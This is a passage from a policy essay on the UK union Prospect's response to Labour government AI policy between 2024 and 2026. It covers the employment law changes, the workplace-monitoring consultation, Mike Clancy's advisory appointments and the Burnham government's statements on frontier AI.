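According to the chair's summary, many participants at Bletchley Park thought that dealing with frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with dealing with existing ones, and many wanted governments to tackle both at once. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, also called for attention to "everyday threats" such as discrimination alongside existential ones.

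The two aims hardly compete as legislation, although ministers' time is limited and a two-day meeting has to leave things out. The TUC AI Bill would regulate employers, while the government's proposed rules would regulate a few developers, so Parliament could pass either or both.

Prospect does not appear to have taken a position on how governments should control the most advanced models. In his statements around the summit, Pakes did not rule out catastrophe, and did not say whether developers should need a licence or have to pass safety tests before releasing a model. Prospect signed a letter that called existential risks remote and said that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". That may be true of habits such as assessing a system before using it and giving people the power to switch it off, but a law on recruitment and dismissal would not stop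 someone from using a powerful model to design a biological weapon.

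## Prospect and Labour's AI policy since July 2024

Labour won the July 2024 general election, and Andrew Pakes won Peterborough for the party by 118 votes. His move to Parliament left Clancy as Prospect's main spokesperson on AI.

Labour entered government with two promises on the subject. Its manifesto promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, much as Conservative ministers had proposed that February. Its separate programme for employment law, the Plan to Make Work Pay, covered surveillance technology at work. As quoted in the TUC's *Make Work Pay* (2026), the plan promised that before introducing such technology, employers would have to consult, negotiate and seek agreement with unions or, where there was no union, with elected staff representatives. Only this second promise would put a duty on employers, so it came much closer to what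 Prospect wanted.

### Labour's first laws

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the government said it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it listed no AI bill for the coming session. Clancy did not mention the omission in Prospect's *Bills such as Employment Rights Bill promise to have a real impact* (2024). He praised the Employment Rights Bill, which he expected to have the biggest effect on working people, and hoped for a "new partnership between business, government and trade unions".

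He was sensible to praise this, since an AI law of the kind Labour had in mind would have done little for most of his members. The Employment Rights Act became law in December 2025. From January 2027 it will let employees claim unfair dismissal after six months instead of two years, which will help some people who are dismissed on the basis of software recommendations. But it contains no duty to consult on surveillance technology. A minister, Lord Leong, had restated that commitment three months before the Act became law, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025).

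Labour changed the law on automated decisions in the direction the Conservatives had intended. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's guide *AI regulation in the UK* notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised the relevant article of the UK GDPR. Organisations may now leave many more significant decisions entirely to software, so an employer needs less justification for using it to reject a job applicant. People can still contest these decisions, and stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

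### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025. Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan's 50 recommendations, and Starmer accepted them all. The government would increase public computing capacity twentyfold, create a National Data Library and set up "AI Growth Zones" where developers could get planning permission for data centres faster.

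Clancy responded warmly in Prospect's *UK can benefit from AI but we need fairness* (2025), saying the government was right to have a plan to put Britain at the forefront of AI. His main request was for the state, business and the workforce to make decisions together. He called this "tripartite collaboration" and considered it the only way to share the rewards.

He was more specific about the civil service, where Prospect represents scientists, engineers and other specialists. He thought AI could relieve them of routine tasks, but wanted departments to consult staff when introducing it and set an example to other employers. According to Dunton (2025), in *Civil servants 'must have voice' in AI rollout, union chief says*, under the plan public bodies were to look for promising tools, pilot them and spread the successful ones widely. The timing of consultation therefore matters, because unions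 that first hear of a tool when a department is ready to extend it nationally will have little chance to change its design. Ministers could grant the request for consultation without legislating because the government is the employer.

Several of Prospect's other points concerned its members' jobs. The first growth zone would be at Culham in Oxfordshire, home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and Clancy welcomed the recognition of Prospect members' work there. He also agreed that nuclear power could supply data centres reliably, and asked ministers to approve Sizewell C and support further large and small reactors. Prospect represents many nuclear workers, so a rapid expansion of AI would bring some of them work even if it threatened other members' jobs. The government committed £14.2 billion to Sizewell C that June, although its reasons went well beyond AI.

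Creative workers had more to lose, because ministers were consulting separately on letting AI developers train models on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. Clancy asked for copyright protection and for developers to disclose whose work they had used. By August 2026 the government had dropped its plan to weaken copyright, according to the TUC's *General Council Report 2026* (2026). The Writers' Guild was still asking for a transparency rule that summer, so the government had met only part of Clancy's request.

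Other unions were less welcoming on the day of the launch. LabourList's *AI* quotes Sharon Graham, Unite's general secretary, warning of surveillance and "discrimination by algorithm" in recruitment, performance assessment and discipline. UNISON's Kate Jones was worried about biased algorithms making decisions on people's welfare, and about ministers listening only to big technology companies. Both unions are affiliated to Labour and help to fund it, unlike Prospect, which received the plan more warmly. Graham's remarks were closer to what Pakes had said in 2023 than Clancy's were.

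Clancy's statement did not mention surveillance, automated dismissal or the TUC AI Bill, although he had spoken at the bill's launch nine months earlier. It also did not discuss the plan's proposals on regulators. Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach* explains that Clifford recommended a more centralised system if existing regulators did not do enough to promote innovation. Clifford's concern that regulators might do too little for industry differed from Pakes's earlier complaint that they cared too little about workers.

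### The missing AI bill

The government's legislative programme of May 2026 again contained no AI bill, an absence the law firm Lewis Silkin called "conspicuous". It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test AI products in sandboxes, which are controlled settings with relaxed rules. The bill would also strengthen regulators' existing duty to consider economic growth. In 2023 the Conservatives had proposed a duty on regulators to consider fairness and the white paper's other principles, but it has never become law.

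Labour has kept the sector-regulator approach it inherited for most uses of AI. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government wanted to regulate most systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). Conservative ministers had asked 14 regulators for their AI plans in 2024, and Labour wrote to 19 in January 2026 to ask how they would enable safe innovation.

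Prospect's national conference in June 2026 passed an emergency motion from its Health and Safety Executive branch calling for a national campaign against deregulation. Clancy welcomed it in *Prospect National Conference 2026* (2026), but did not connect it with AI. Delegates also passed four motions on AI. Clancy wrote that these put the union in a "more front-foot posture" and that it would campaign harder on AI, partly by using its "increasing influence in government".

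### Clancy's government appointments

That influence came mainly from appointments. In January 2026 the government created an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor how AI affects jobs and advise ministers when new policies are needed. It appointed Clancy to the unit's expert panel, along with the economists Diane Coyle and Daniel Susskind and representatives of the Institute for the Future of Work and the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' body.

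Markson (2026) reports in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* that the panel offers "strategic insight". The panel cannot make rules for employers, and ministers can ignore its advice. However, it gives Prospect a regular opportunity to argue its case to officials whose job includes deciding when to recommend new policy. Unions had no such opportunity on the AI Council that Pakes criticised in 2023.

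Clancy gave his reasons for joining in Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and future of work panel* (2026). He said workers could benefit from AI only if the government prepared people for change and the workforce had "a real voice in the process". He also wanted a coordinated workforce plan, because employers who cut junior and graduate jobs now may lack experienced staff later. Legislation on automated decisions would not solve this problem, because a company can consult its staff properly, treat every applicant fairly and still stop hiring graduates.

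In June Clancy became co-chair of the Early Careers Jobs Alliance with Katie Gallagher, managing director of the industry body Manchester Digital. According to the government's press release *Entry-level jobs support, AI bootcamps and tech training* (2026), the alliance has £20 million of backing to study how entry-level work is changing and help businesses redesign jobs without closing off routes into a career. It would start with digital and technology companies, then extend to the other seven sectors in the government's industrial strategy, and publish early findings in the autumn. Clancy warned against cutting off young people's chances to learn "in the relentless search for efficiency".

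A co-chair has more say than a panel member over what a body studies and recommends. But the alliance produces evidence and practical help, and an employer that prefers to replace its trainees with software can decline the help. The TUC's newsletter *Workers and Machines* reported that Clancy would also be involved in a new AI and Economics Institute, which will assess AI's effects on the labour market and the wider economy.

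The TUC was cautious about the June package. In the Morning Star's *Labour's AI support package lacks 'concrete action,' unions say*, Kate Bell described it as "tentative first steps towards a pro-worker AI agenda". She called the announcements on skills and early careers a good start, but wanted workers to have seats on company boards and legal rights to decide how employers introduce AI. Clancy did not ask for legislation in his statement that day.

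### The consultation on workplace monitoring

On 8 July 2026 the government opened a consultation on its surveillance pledge. BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies* explains that the consultation's definition of monitoring technology includes any digital tool that collects, tracks, analyses or makes decisions using data about workers, whether they are in the workplace or at home. The rules would apply in England, Scotland and Wales, but not in Northern Ireland, where employment law is devolved.

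Ministers offered three options:

- A legal duty on employers to consult unions or elected staff representatives before introducing certain technologies. Employers who failed to do so could have to pay compensation known as protective awards.
- A statutory code of practice, with guidance to accompany it.
- Guidance alone, with no legal force.

Suppose a call centre wants software that scores its staff on their tone of voice and typing speed. Under the first option, managers would have to discuss the software with staff representatives before switching it on, if the duty covered it. Managers could ignore a code more easily, although tribunals commonly take such codes into account when deciding related claims. Guidance would leave the decision to managers, and Birketts' *New rules for workplace monitoring* notes that the government accepted guidance might have limited effect because compliance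 would be voluntary.

The government did not say which option it preferred, according to Pinsent Masons' *'Consult first' duty considered for use of employee monitoring tech*. This was a retreat from the Plan to Make Work Pay, which had presented consultation and negotiation as the minimum, because two of the three options would not guarantee either.

The first option would be a substantial gain for Prospect. It would give legal force to Pakes's argument that workers should be able to negotiate with the manager behind the algorithm, including in companies that recognise no union. But it would fall well short of the TUC AI Bill, which would also give rights to rejected applicants such as Ms Smith.

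Prospect does not appear to have published its own response before the consultation closed on 30 September. The TUC submitted one, citing a 2020 Prospect survey of 7,500 members in which more than 70% of respondents had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey is old and covers only union members, but it supports the case for a duty better than Prospect's 2023 poll does, because respondents were judging their own employers' conduct.

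### The TUC Congress of September 2026

Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister by the time the TUC held its annual Congress in Brighton. *What happened at TUC Congress?* (Jarvis, 2026) describes a much more optimistic mood than in recent years. But on AI, the TUC's General Council told delegates that the promised bill "has not materialised". It wanted the government to deliver the surveillance pledge in full and extend collective bargaining to technology. It also thought the slow adoption of AI, which ministers were anxious to speed up, gave unions leverage.

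The Communication Workers Union proposed the main AI motion, number 61. It called for a new national AI plan that would give workers' rights and public safety the same weight as growth and national security. It also sought a new regulatory framework and stronger enforcement powers for the Fair Work Agency, the state body that enforces some employment rights. UNISON proposed adding a legal duty on public bodies to disclose their use of AI and consult unions before deploying it. This would require all public bodies to do what Clancy had asked of the civil service in 2025.

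Motion 62, from the finance union Aegis, was closer to Prospect's central demand. It called for a law requiring employers to consult and negotiate with recognised unions before introducing AI that affects jobs or working conditions. The TUC's *Congress 2026 Provisional Agenda* (2026) shows that Prospect neither proposed nor sought to amend any of the five motions devoted to AI.

Prospect did raise AI elsewhere on the agenda. In its motion on Europe, it argued that the EU was deciding matters vital to British workers, including the regulation of AI, while Britain had no say. It also proposed amending another union's motion so that private companies that benefit from government investment, including in technology, would have to provide good, unionised jobs. Such conditions could apply to data centre operators without an AI law, but only to those that benefit from public money.

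### The Burnham government

Burnham's government has spoken more urgently about AI than Starmer's did, mostly because of the dangers of the most powerful models. In September it declined to support a backbench bill to ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said soon afterwards that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites a lawyer at CMS who said this overstated the position, because a developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks a civil claim but probably not prosecution.

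In October the government quietly proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted the government to go further. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Most of these gaps concerned developers, but the committee also listed redress for people harmed by AI and protection for whistleblowers, both familiar union concerns.

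Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which systems might improve themselves without human control. He promised to seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for the agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. None specifically concerns employers, and Burnham announced no AI bill.

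Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December and rejected a new law on frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that he feared companies would respond by withholding their best models from Britain. He also said that no single country could pass such a law.

This is a serious objection to regulating American developers, on whom Britain depends, but it has little bearing on the law Prospect wants. A duty to consult staff about monitoring software would apply to employers in Britain, and an AI company would have little reason to withdraw its models because a British bank had to consult its employees before using them.

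Prospect does not appear to have reacted publicly to Burnham's statement or Reynolds's interview.

### Whether advisory seats help to win a law

Clancy's appointments address one of the union's oldest complaints, that ministers made AI policy without workers. He has asked for tripartite decisions since at least January 2025, so the union could hardly refuse the appointments when ministers offered them. They may help with graduate recruitment in particular, where better evidence and employers' cooperation could achieve more than a legal duty.

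The risk is that the government comes to treat consultation with union leaders as a substitute for rights at work. Clancy now helps to run a programme that ministers present as proof of their "pro-worker" approach, which could make it awkward for him to attack them for failing to legislate. His statements on joining the panel and the alliance did not mention the TUC AI Bill, but a general secretary welcoming an appointment would not normally list his unmet demands. Prospect still called for the Bill "in full" in 2026, and its conference voted for a more assertive campaign after he had joined the panel.

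There is also little sign that the appointments have brought a law closer. The surveillance pledge predates them, and ministers weakened it to one of three options after Clancy joined the panel. John McDonnell, a Labour MP who works with the National Union of Journalists in Parliament, said in June that campaigners were "not getting very far" in securing firm commitments to legislate, according to The Freelance's *'No means no'* (2026).

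Pakes's comparison with health and safety suggests how a national advisory role and legal powers in the workplace can work together. Unions have long influenced the rules through their role in the national body that oversees workplace safety, and safety representatives have legal powers to inspect individual workplaces and investigate accidents. On AI, Prospect has gained something like the national role without the workplace powers. The first option in the monitoring consultation would provide some of those powers, but the government does not appear to have announced its choice by early December.
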